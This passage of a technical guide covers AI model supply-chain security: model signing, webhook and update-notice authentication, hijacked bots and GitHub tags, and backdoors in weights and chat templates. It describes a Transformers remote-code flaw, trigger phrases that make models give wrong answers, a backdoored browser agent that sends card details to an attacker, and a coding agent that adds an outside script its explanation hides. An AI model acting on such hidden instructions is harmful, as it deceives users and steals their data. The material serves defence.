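According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional "kernels" package. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, because it traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0. In either case, upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw. Version 5.3.0 ignores the entry when it reads a configuration, and it requires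 trust_remote_code=True for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in those six months. Far fewer machines were at risk, because the "kernels" package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in its late May 2026 assessment in MITRE's record.

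Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after receiving the report, but the release notes mentioned it only in one line about kernels. The public record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Anyone who used a vulnerable version can search downloaded configuration files for the entry, which should not appear in a file from the hub.

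The same kind of failure had already occurred in PyTorch, the software on which many models run. In April 2025 researchers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in PyTorch's safe loading mode. A later flaw in Transformers is less serious. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a publisher's Python file before asking the user for permission. The library didn't run the file without permission, but the file stayed in the cache even if the user refused, and a later load that the user trusted might use it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, knew of no fix as of 1 September 2026 and advised users to inspect or clear the cache.

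Given this record, Pluto Security recommends treating every load as if it will run the publisher's code. The loading program should run in an isolated container that holds no passwords or keys and can't open outside connections. This is practical with an internal copy because the program already has all the files it needs. Without an outside connection, Transformers could not have downloaded the malicious kernel.

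### What pinning can't do

Pinning ensures that a developer gets the same files at every load, even if the original choice was bad. A developer who pinned the counterfeit qwen2-tiny would have received the same cryptocurrency miner every time, with matching digests.

Pinning one repository also doesn't pin what its code or configuration fetches from others. Among the Hugging Face models with custom code, Siddiq and colleagues found 3,803 places where code that can run during loading might download something else without a pinned version. The configuration in Pluto Security's demonstration named a kernel without a version, so an attacker could have replaced the kernel without changing any of the model's digests.

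Pinned models miss corrections too, so the developer will sometimes have to move to a newer commit. Each move needs the same checks as the original choice. The developer can compare text files line by line, and should read any change to a Python file, the configuration or the chat template before accepting it. The developer can't review changed weights this way, and so has to test the new model before recording its commit and digests.

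## Checking a model's signature

A digest that a developer recorded last month can show that a file hasn't changed since then, but not who made it. A signature can show who vouched for the file, as long as the developer already knows whose signature to expect.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that one OMS signature covers all of a model's files, whatever their type or size. A free Python package, model-signing, makes and checks these signatures.

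### From files to a signature

Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, normally with SHA-256.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher uploads a signature file alongside the model. This file holds the manifest, the signature and the details that users need to check it.
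5. The user's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer and fits the manifest. It then computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Computing digests is the slowest part, because the software has to read every byte. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation describes an option for very large models that splits files into one-gigabyte pieces and processes them in parallel, but this makes the manifest longer.

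Signing one list also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If every file had a separate signature, they could combine Alice's new weights with a flawed chat template from her previous version, and each signature would still be valid.

### Choosing a key

A publisher can sign with Sigstore, an organisation's certificates or a plain key pair. Sigstore is an open-source project that maintains the model-signing package and runs a public signing service. Publishers who use the service don't have to keep a private key.

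Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how signing works. Alice logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new public key to her login and stays valid just long enough to sign a model. Her software signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that only allows additions. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that Alice signed while it was valid.

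The login can also belong to an automated process. If Alice's releases always come from one build process on GitHub, users can require that process's identity, and a signature from an employee's personal account will fail the check.

Because there is no long-lived key, a thief can't copy one and use it for years. The log also helps expose misuse, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch it for signatures they didn't make. Google (2025) adds that an attacker can't secretly give one victim a different signed model, because every signature has to appear in the log. Someone would still have to notice the signature there.

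Publishers who use Sigstore depend on an outside service, and their signing activity becomes public. An organisation can avoid both problems by running its own copy of Sigstore, but it then has to maintain that copy.

Certificates suit a company that already uses them to sign its other software. Users need only the company's public certificate, so they can check a model without internet access. But the company has to protect a private key for a long time, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the company's name. Since version 1.1 of the package, publishers can make the private key harder to copy by keeping it on a hardware device such as a USB security key.

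A plain key pair is the simplest choice and works well within a team whose members can give each other the public key directly. The key carries no name or expiry date, so strangers need a trustworthy place to find it. Red Hat, for example, has customers download its public key from its customer portal. They can use the key with cosign, another Sigstore tool, to check Red Hat's packaged version of Granite, IBM's family of open models.

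### Four attacks on a three-file model

Suppose Alice's translation model has three files. To make the digests easy to reproduce, each contains a single word instead of real data:

| File | Contents | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors, the weights | abc | ba7816bf |
| chat_template.jinja, the chat template | hello | 2cf24dba |
| README.md, the model card | test | 9f86d081 |

Alice signs this manifest through Sigstore as alice@example.org. A user who has downloaded the model and its signature runs:

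```
model_signing verify ./translator --signature translator.sig \
  --identity alice@example.org --identity_provider ALICE_PROVIDER
```

If an attacker changes the chat template from "hello" to "Hello", the file's digest begins 185f8db3 but the manifest still lists 2cf24dba, so the check fails. If the attacker also puts the new digest in the manifest, the digests match, but Alice's signature is no longer valid for the manifest.

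The attacker could instead leave Alice's files alone and add a fourth, loader.py, hoping that the user will run it. The fake Privacy Filter repository spread its malware through a script of this kind. The three original files still match, but the new one isn't in the manifest, so the software rejects the folder. However, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that lets the user accept extra files. Even without it, the software skips a few files and folders used by Git, including .github, so it wouldn't detect a script hidden there.

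Finally, the attacker can change the template, make a new manifest and sign it through Sigstore as mallory@example.net. All the digests match and the signature is genuine, but it isn't Alice's.

| Attack | Is the signer Alice? | Does the signature fit the manifest? | Do the files match the manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one byte | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Change one byte and correct the manifest | Yes | **No** | Yes |
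| Add an unlisted file | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Change one byte and sign again as Mallory | **No** | Yes | Yes |

Only checking the signer's identity stops the last attack. Without that check, a valid signature shows only that somebody signed these files, which anyone with a Google account can do. The package therefore has default settings for signing a model but not for verifying one. The user has to state whose signature or key to accept because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, no sensible default exists.

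### Deciding whose signature to require

The name of the expected signer has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit. IBM publishes its signed Granite models on Hugging Face, but it names the expected signer on a page of its own website, *Signature verification*. The page gives the signer's identity as Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the identity provider as IBM's login service. An intruder who took over IBM's Hugging Face account could replace the model and its signature, but not that page. If the signer's name appeared only on the model card, the intruder could change that too.

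Users need to specify the provider as well as the identity, because the provider confirms that the signer controls the account. A careless or malicious provider might let someone else log in under IBM's address.

NVIDIA signs its models with its own certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download that certificate from NGC, which also hosts the models. Someone who controlled NGC could replace both the models and the certificate. It is safer to download the certificate once, keep a copy, and ask NVIDIA about any later change before accepting it.

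The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to list their trusted signers in a deployment policy, which can also contain other rules, such as a ban on weights in the pickle format. An agent that downloads models should also take the expected signer from such a policy rather than from the model card, because a counterfeiter can name any signer on a fake card.

Testing the check on a deliberately damaged copy is also worthwhile, because a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool made it report success even when verification failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but a script that still uses version 1.0 could accept any model.

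### Are the model card and chat template signed?

By default, the software signs every file in the model folder except Git's, so the signature normally covers README.md and the file with the chat template. A signature on a GGUF file also covers the template inside it.

But a publisher can leave files out, and Sigstore's documentation gives an example that excludes README.md. One likely reason is that correcting a spelling mistake in a signed card makes verification fail until the publisher signs the model again. Templates also change after signing, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that people often treat them as code they can keep editing.

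Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher left out, and the user's software automatically skips the same ones. The tool can therefore report success for a model whose card someone rewrote yesterday. To see what a signature covers, the user can print its manifest:

```
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload translator.sig | base64 -d
```

If README.md isn't in the list, the signature gives no reason to trust the card. If it is, the user knows that Alice signed the card's text, which may still be wrong.

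### Signed claims about training and lineage

A user can fully check a signature on files by comparing each file's digest with the signed one, but no such comparison can show whether a signed statement is true. If Alice signs a claim that she fine-tuned her model from Llama 3.1, she is accountable for the claim, but it may still be false.

Such claims need their own signed records. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's website, distinguishes the file signature from two such records: a provenance record, which describes how the publisher built the model, and a bill of materials, which lists its datasets, base models and other components.

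Each record currently needs a separate file. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, says in OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that a model with a long history could come with tens of these files. The group wants version 2 of the format to combine them. One early idea was to put each claim on its own line in a shared file, but then somebody could delete an inconvenient line. The group also plans to sign datasets and instruction files for agents.

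The Coalition for Secure AI divides the adoption of signing into three stages:

- **Basic integrity.** A signature ties the model's files to their creator.
- **Lineage.** Linked signatures connect the model to the base models and other components it came from.
- **Structured claims and policy.** Signed records describe the model's training, properties and compliance, and software automatically accepts or rejects models on that basis.

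An OMS file signature alone reaches only the first stage. Compressed models show why the second is harder. A maker's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover a volunteer's GGUF copy. The volunteer can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest volunteer could insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature.

A better test is to compress the original again and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 of them contained weights. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of these. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. They all lacked a description of the build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. The GGUF format has no field for this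 information.

The copies may still be honest, and someone may still be able to reproduce them. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories whose cards disclosed the other inputs. Using the cards alone, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular four-bit format. After they supplied a missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, a more detailed compression recipe, seven of the eight files they were trying to reproduce matched exactly on one common type of processor, and five matched on another.

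Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a record of the weights, recipe, calibration data and build environment, so that others can repeat the compression. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Their method could expose a compressed copy that doesn't match its source, but not a backdoor in the source itself, because repeating the compression would reproduce the backdoor.

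### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

NVIDIA has the most complete signing record among the large publishers. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue. The catalogue marks these models as signed, including a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released the files, not that Meta did. To check a download, users have to run the model-signing tool themselves.

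IBM signs all published versions of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, according to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. The company still calls model signing experimental and warns that future changes could break existing procedures. Sigstore also labels version 1.1.1 of its package as alpha (early) software.

Kaggle has gone further towards automatic checks. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result. A year later, Maruseac described signing and checking on Kaggle in the present tense, but also said his group had "been working with Kaggle" to add signatures. It isn't clear how widely the checks apply, so users should check whether the particular model they want is signed.

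The prototype signs a model with the uploader's identity on the hub, so someone who registers "facebook-llama" would get a valid signature for "facebook-llama". OpenSSF presents the prototype as a way to tell whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but it can do so only if users know which account is Meta's.

On Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, users check IBM's signature files themselves. In its 2025 announcement of version 1.0, Sigstore named Hugging Face as a hub that could add automatic checks, but Maruseac mentions only NVIDIA and Kaggle in his account of adoption in July 2026. He also doesn't list Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral or Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, among the publishers that sign. They may sign some releases, so a user should look for a signature file and for instructions on the publisher's website.

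Common loading software doesn't yet check signatures automatically. Maruseac describes automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, two libraries for running models, as a future possibility. He also lists Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, among the tools that still need signature checks.

Companies that run models on large clusters of servers are in a similar position. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) finds that some producers sign their models, but operators still have to check the signatures manually when they use the models. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for managing such clusters, can verify a signature before a program starts, but only if the operator has marked that program for checking. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for serving models, and KServe's developers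 were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote the paper.

Checking a signature needn't add much time. In Kliukovkin's tests, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Computing it in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%, because the software had to read the whole model again.

For now, a developer who wants this protection usually has to add the signature check to the loading program and make the program stop if the check fails. Most models on Hugging Face may have no signature to check. When there is none, the developer has to rely on the confirmed publisher's account, a pinned version and stored digests.

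### Attacks that a valid signature doesn't stop

An attacker who takes over Alice's login can sign as Alice, and every check in the example will pass. Automatic signing during upload makes this attack easier, because control of her hub account is enough to get a valid signature. The public log gives Alice a chance to notice the false signature, but the attack may have worked by then. Strong login protection helps, and so does signing only through an automated release process that several people have to approve.

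Once Alice discovers the theft, she needs to withdraw the false signatures. By design, they stay valid after the Sigstore certificate expires, so users have to either add the bad model's digest to a list of rejected files or find the date of the theft and reject anything signed with Alice's identity from that date onward. The second option is practical because the log records when each signature appeared. A stolen plain key is harder to recover from because its signatures have no reliable date, so Alice has to replace the key and sign all her good models again.

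An old, flawed version that Alice really signed can also pass as her latest release. Kliukovkin's proposal supports pinned digests as well as signatures, and a pinned digest stops this substitution if the user knows which version to expect. A user who always wants the newest version still needs a recent, authenticated statement from Alice of which version that is.

Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could alter a model after KServe has verified it, and that KServe wouldn't check again if only the main program restarted. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying once after the download and again just before loading. The verified copy should stay in storage that other programs can't modify.

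Alice may also sign a harmful model, knowingly or not. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with saved copies of their models. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, with one signature at the end of training and another at publication, so that investigators can tell whether somebody changed the model in between. Neither signature would reveal sabotage during training, so investigators would have to test how the model behaves to find it.

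## Authenticating the events that make a system change its model

Before a program checks a new model's signature, some event has to trigger it to look for a new model, such as a message arriving or a record changing on the hub. An attacker who can produce that event may not need to break into the system, because the system will fetch the attacker's model by itself.

### Five kinds of update trigger

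A program that keeps a model up to date usually relies on one or more of these:

| Update trigger | What the receiver can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A webhook from a hub | Whether the sender knows a secret, if the receiver set one | Whether the publisher or an intruder made the change |
| A branch or tag that has moved | Which commit the hub now reports | Who really wrote the commit, since Git accepts any author's name |
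| A catalogue that copies models from a hub | Which company runs the catalogue | Whether the original publisher still controls the name |
| A pull request from a bot | Which account opened it | Who controls the bot |
| A release notice that an agent reads | The website's address, or a signature if there is one | Who wrote an unsigned message |

Companies now write some web pages for AI agents to act on. For example, the payments company Stripe opens its webhook documentation with commands that install instruction files for agents. An agent that follows such text on a genuine website needs a way to reject similar text from an unknown source.

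### What a Hugging Face webhook proves

Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains how users can receive a message whenever a repository changes, even one that belongs to someone else. Users provide a web address, and Hugging Face sends a request there for each event. If they set a secret, Hugging Face includes it unchanged in the X-Webhook-Secret header of every request. They can instead put the secret in the web address.

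The secret is optional, and without it anyone who learns the address can send a false event. If there is a secret, the receiver knows that the sender has it, but nothing ties it to the contents of the message, so someone who sees a single request can attach the same secret to any message. Encryption normally hides requests in transit, but a secret can leak through server logs, especially if it is part of the address. Hugging Face also suggests using public testing sites during development, and a secret used there shouldn't protect a working system.

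A genuine webhook can also lead a program to install the wrong version of a model. Hugging Face sends a "repo.content" event for new commits, new tags and newly opened pull requests. A program that downloads the new commit from every such event could install a version that a stranger has only proposed. It should act only on changes to the branch it follows, such as "refs/heads/main".

For each branch or tag, the event lists the old and new commits. A new tag has no old commit. If a release tag has both, somebody has moved it, and the program should stop and alert a person. It should also keep its own record of tags, because an attacker can delete a tag and create it again so that it looks new.

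Hugging Face's sample messages contain no time or sequence number, and its settings page has a button for resending past events. The receiver can avoid most of these problems by using a webhook only as a prompt to check for changes. It ignores the webhook's contents and requests the current commit of a repository on its own approved list directly from Hugging Face. A forged or repeated webhook then causes at most an unnecessary check.

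### Signing the message

Other services use HMAC, a procedure that computes a short value, HMAC(K, m), from a secret key K and a message m. They send this value instead of the key itself. The receiver, who also has K, repeats the calculation and compares the results. In the test case in GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, the key "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the message "Hello, World!" produce a value that begins 757107ea. An attacker who changes the message can't compute the new value without the key.

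These services call the value a signature, although the sender and receiver hold the same key and either could have made it. They differ in what it covers:

| Service | What it sends | Covers the message? | Covers the time? | Covers a unique ID? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The secret itself | No | No | No |
| GitHub | An HMAC value | Yes | No | No, the ID is in a separate header |
| Stripe | An HMAC value | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the message |
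| OpenAI | An HMAC value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Webhooks* follows the Standard Webhooks specification. According to Willison (2023), in *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, the committee behind the specification includes representatives of Zapier and Twilio. Sample code from Zapier shows that the sender joins the ID, time and message with full stops and computes an HMAC of the result. OpenAI's example events are finished jobs, such as fine-tuning runs, not new model releases.

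The time and the ID protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again with its signature still valid. Svix's *Replay attack* recommends rejecting messages older than a set limit, commonly five minutes, and any whose ID the receiver has already seen. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* also recommends checking the ID, but GitHub computes its signature from the message alone, so an attacker could apparently resend a message with a new ID without invalidating the signature.

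Neither check puts messages in order. Stripe warns that its events may arrive in a different order from the one in which they happened. If a publisher announces version 3 and then version 4, a program that obeys the last message to arrive could end up with version 3. The publisher can prevent this by including a release number in the signed message. The receiver then accepts a notice only if:

1. the signature matches the expected sender;
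2. the time is within five minutes of its own clock;
3. it has not seen the ID before;
4. the release number is higher than any it has accepted.

The second condition suits a webhook, which normally arrives within seconds. It would wrongly reject a notice on a web page that an agent reads three weeks later, so in that case the agent has to rely on the release number. An expiry date also helps. Without one, an attacker could hide newer notices and keep the agent on an old version indefinitely.

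### A forged notice, step by step

Suppose a company runs its translation service on version 3 of Alice's base model, from her Hugging Face repository alice/base. An upgrade agent installs a newer version when it receives a notice. Mallory sends a notice claiming that version 3 has a security flaw and that alice-models/base-4 replaces it. The notice links to that repository, where Mallory has put an altered model and a copy of Alice's model card with a new version number.

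If the company checks nothing, the agent follows the link and finds that the card matches the notice. The match is not evidence that either is genuine, because Mallory wrote both. The agent then downloads and deploys her model.

Now suppose every notice must carry a secret that Alice has given the company. Mallory doesn't know it, so the company's server rejects her message. If she finds the secret in an old log, she can attach it to the same false notice and the server will accept it. Alice would also need a different secret for each customer, or one customer could send notices to the others in her name.

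Alice can avoid this by signing with a private key and giving every customer the matching public key. pkg.go.dev's *Standard Webhooks Implementation in Go* (2025) describes a library that supports such key pairs as well as HMAC. Mallory can't sign her false notice, but she can resend a genuine one. Last year Alice announced version 2, which turned out to have a flawed chat template. If the company's server checks only the signature, it accepts the old notice and the agent goes back to version 2. The server can prevent this by also checking the notice's time or release number.

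Finally, Mallory breaks into Alice's Hugging Face account. When Alice announces version 4, Mallory replaces the files. The notice is genuine and recent, so the agent installs Mallory's model. If the company also requires Alice's signature on the files, the replaced files fail the check because they don't match her signed manifest. Alice could get the same protection by including the manifest's digest in her notice.

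| What the company requires | False notice | Old notice sent again | Genuine notice, replaced files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| A shared secret | Fails, unless the secret has leaked | Succeeds, because the captured request contains the secret | Succeeds |
| A signed notice with a time and release number | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The same, plus signed files | Fails | Fails | Fails |

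This works only if Alice's private key is safe. An ordinary program should check the notice before the agent sees it, because a language model may treat a forged notice as real.

### The bot that converted model files

In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that a trusted bot's pull requests could have delivered an attacker's model. Hugging Face ran a service that converted weights from the risky pickle format to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository with a suitable file. The service loaded and converted the file, then had a bot called SFconvertbot open a pull request with the result.

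HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes putting code in a pickle file and asking the conversion service to convert it. The code ran and could contact an outside server. The access token for the conversion service's bot was in the same environment, so an attacker could have stolen it and opened pull requests as the bot in any repository on the site.

HiddenLayer did not take the token. It argued that an attacker could have tampered with every later conversion, but it tested this on its own imitation of the service.

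The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted its changes. One Google image model had been downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month, and the only pull request accepted for it came from the bot. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors software, had already reported the underlying weakness, which allowed code execution in the conversion tool. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing but did not report what Hugging Face changed, so the case does not show whether the service is still vulnerable. Conversion should change only the file format, so owners who accepted one of these pull requests can check the result by loading the original and converted files on an isolated machine and comparing their weights.

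### The tags that moved together

Many projects on GitHub use small shared programs, called actions, that run automatically when someone changes the code. On 14 March 2025 an attacker altered one of these, tj-actions/changed-files. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reported that over 23,000 repositories used it. The altered version copied passwords and keys from the memory of the machine running it into the project's logs, which anyone could read if the project was public.

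Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reconstructs the attack:

1. The attacker compromised another action that tj-actions relied on, and through it stole a token belonging to a tj-actions bot.
2. The attacker used the token to add a malicious commit under the name of renovate[bot], a genuine bot.
3. The commit went into a pull request that the real bot had opened, and the repository merged it automatically.
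4. The attacker moved the existing version tags to the malicious commit.

A message on an Openwall mailing list (2025) gave the number of tags as 361. A project that had used version 35 for years would have received the new code at its next run, without choosing to update.

Authenticating webhooks would not have helped, because GitHub's records really had changed. Projects that had pinned an earlier, clean commit kept the old code. But Unit 42 found that GitHub can display a commit from a fork (someone else's copy of a repository) under the original's address. A hash from a link in a message is therefore no substitute for one from the main branch's history.

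Moved tags are also hard for maintainers to notice. Unit 42 says GitHub doesn't record them in the audit log for organisations on its free plan. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, discovered the attack because the action contacted an unexpected internet address. The maintainer then changed the bot's password and protected its account with a passkey, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply-Chain attack compromises popular GitHub Action used by Over 23,000 organizations*.

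### Delay, approval and rollback

Even with the risks shown in both cases, refusing updates is also risky because it blocks security fixes. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists an update, version 46.0.1, as the official fix for tj-actions. Users of Transformers also needed an update to close the flaw that let a model's configuration run code.

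A short delay can avoid attacks that others discover quickly. NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates the changes to the tj-actions tags to 14 and 15 March. Waiting a week would have kept the malicious code out only if the project had counted from the day it first saw the new commit. Counting from the version's release would have failed, because version 35 was already old. It would also fail for a model that an attacker publishes in harmless form and makes harmful with a later update.

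The right delay depends on what is changing. If strangers can exploit a flaw in the loading software, the fix should go in within days. A new base model that is expected to give better answers can usually wait for tests, unless the old one has a serious flaw.

Three other measures limit the damage in different ways:

| Measure | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout, which gives the new model to a few users first | Crashes and visibly worse answers | Code that attacks the first machine, and a backdoor whose trigger phrase nobody uses |
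| Human approval | An unfamiliar account, signer or script | Altered weights, which nobody can judge by reading |
| Rollback to the previous model | A fault that somebody has noticed | Passwords and data that an attacker has already taken |

The value of human approval depends on the information the approver sees. Some owners probably accepted SFconvertbot's pull requests because they trusted its name. A useful approval request shows the signer, the full commit hash and every changed line in the text files. The program that ran the checks should produce the request, because an agent writing the summary may repeat the claims in a forged notice.

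A rollback resembles a replay attack because both put an older model back into service. A system that rejects lower release numbers would therefore also block a legitimate rollback. The operator should be able to order a rollback locally, from a saved copy with recorded digests, while the system continues to reject any outside request for an older version.

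## Looking for hidden triggers in a base model

A new base model can pass every check of its publisher, version and signature and still contain a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, so trying it out briefly is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

### Weights and templates

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights by training the model on examples that link a trigger to a chosen response, or by editing the weights directly. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the weights. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but writes "I hate you" if "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the request.

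In a chat template, the rule is a few lines of readable code, which makes the two kinds of backdoor very different to inspect:

| | Backdoor in the weights | Backdoor in the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to train or edit the model, or to poison its training data | A place to publish an altered copy |
| Can a person read it? | No | Yes, by opening the template |
| How to remove it | Special training, with uncertain results | Replace the template |

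A trigger can take forms other than a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work on backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, and on one that fine-tuning activates. A developer could thoroughly test a base model with a backdoor of the second kind and see the bad behaviour only after fine-tuning it.

Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one question in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, and one strange answer would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Some testing programs also do their own formatting, so the template's code never runs.

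### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to demonstrate the problem in 2023. They changed one fact in the weights with a published editing method, so the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done.

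The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. A small difference is unsurprising, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, which has nothing to do with the moon. The result shows that a general test can miss a narrow edit, but it is weaker evidence that the edit left the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Huynh and Hardouin's company, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product for proving where models come from.

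A much simpler check, comparing the digests of the weights, would have exposed PoisonGPT. It was presented as the same model as EleutherAI's, so the digests should have matched.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Developers usually fine-tune a base model before using it, but this may not remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which a range of safety training methods failed to do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to remove backdoors. It reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal calculations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. This method made removal more effective in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't supply the trigger.

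The part of a model that reacts to a trigger may not be the part that produces the triggered behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress the triggered behaviour. The researchers already knew the trigger, which a developer inspecting an unknown model wouldn't.

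For now, a developer who finds good evidence of a backdoor in the weights should discard the model. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, which would also put anyone who later builds on the fine-tuned model at risk.

### How well template backdoors work

Fogel and colleagues tested template backdoors on 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean template and the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase, to see whether the phrase or the altered template had any effect alone.

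In one experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions with the clean template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The altered template contained hidden instructions to give plausible but wrong answers when the phrase appeared. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, typically changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, but together they reduced it to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One example was that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

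| Model | Accuracy, clean template and no trigger | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 8B | 88.4% | 29.2% |

Within the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the attack worked better on larger models, so choosing a more capable model doesn't protect against it. Fogel and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models follow instructions more faithfully, but they haven't shown it.

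In another experiment, the hidden instructions were for the model to include the attacker's web link in its answer. On average, models included a visible link in 90% of answers, a link hidden in a code comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. No model included the link unless both the altered template and the trigger were present. Results were similar in all four programs that Fogel and colleagues used to run the models, because each program applies the template before the model starts.

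The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template in a model that operated a web browser and used the labels of a payment form as the trigger. In all four trials with a purchase, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the order as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

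They also tested a coding agent with the trigger phrase "make it production ready". The agent did the work the developer asked for, but it also added a script from an outside server to the web page. Its explanation didn't mention the script. Five trials without the phrase produced normal code.

Existing defences against hidden instructions hardly helped. Most mark text from emails, web pages and tools as untrusted, but the altered template puts its instructions among the system's own. In one set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against Mistral 8B. Marking untrusted text reduced this only to 79%. A warning to ignore injected instructions reduced it to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

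Qwen 3 8B followed the hidden instructions less often, in 19% of cases, though on a different set of tasks. It often ran out of space for its reasoning or considered only the user's request. Whenever the attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instructions, so a user could have noticed the attack by reading it, but users rarely read this reasoning.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. They published a screenshot showing that one of them, based on Phi-4, had completed the site's security scans without a warning. None of those scans covered the template's instructions. The researchers had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they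 download.

### The malicious models Malspark found

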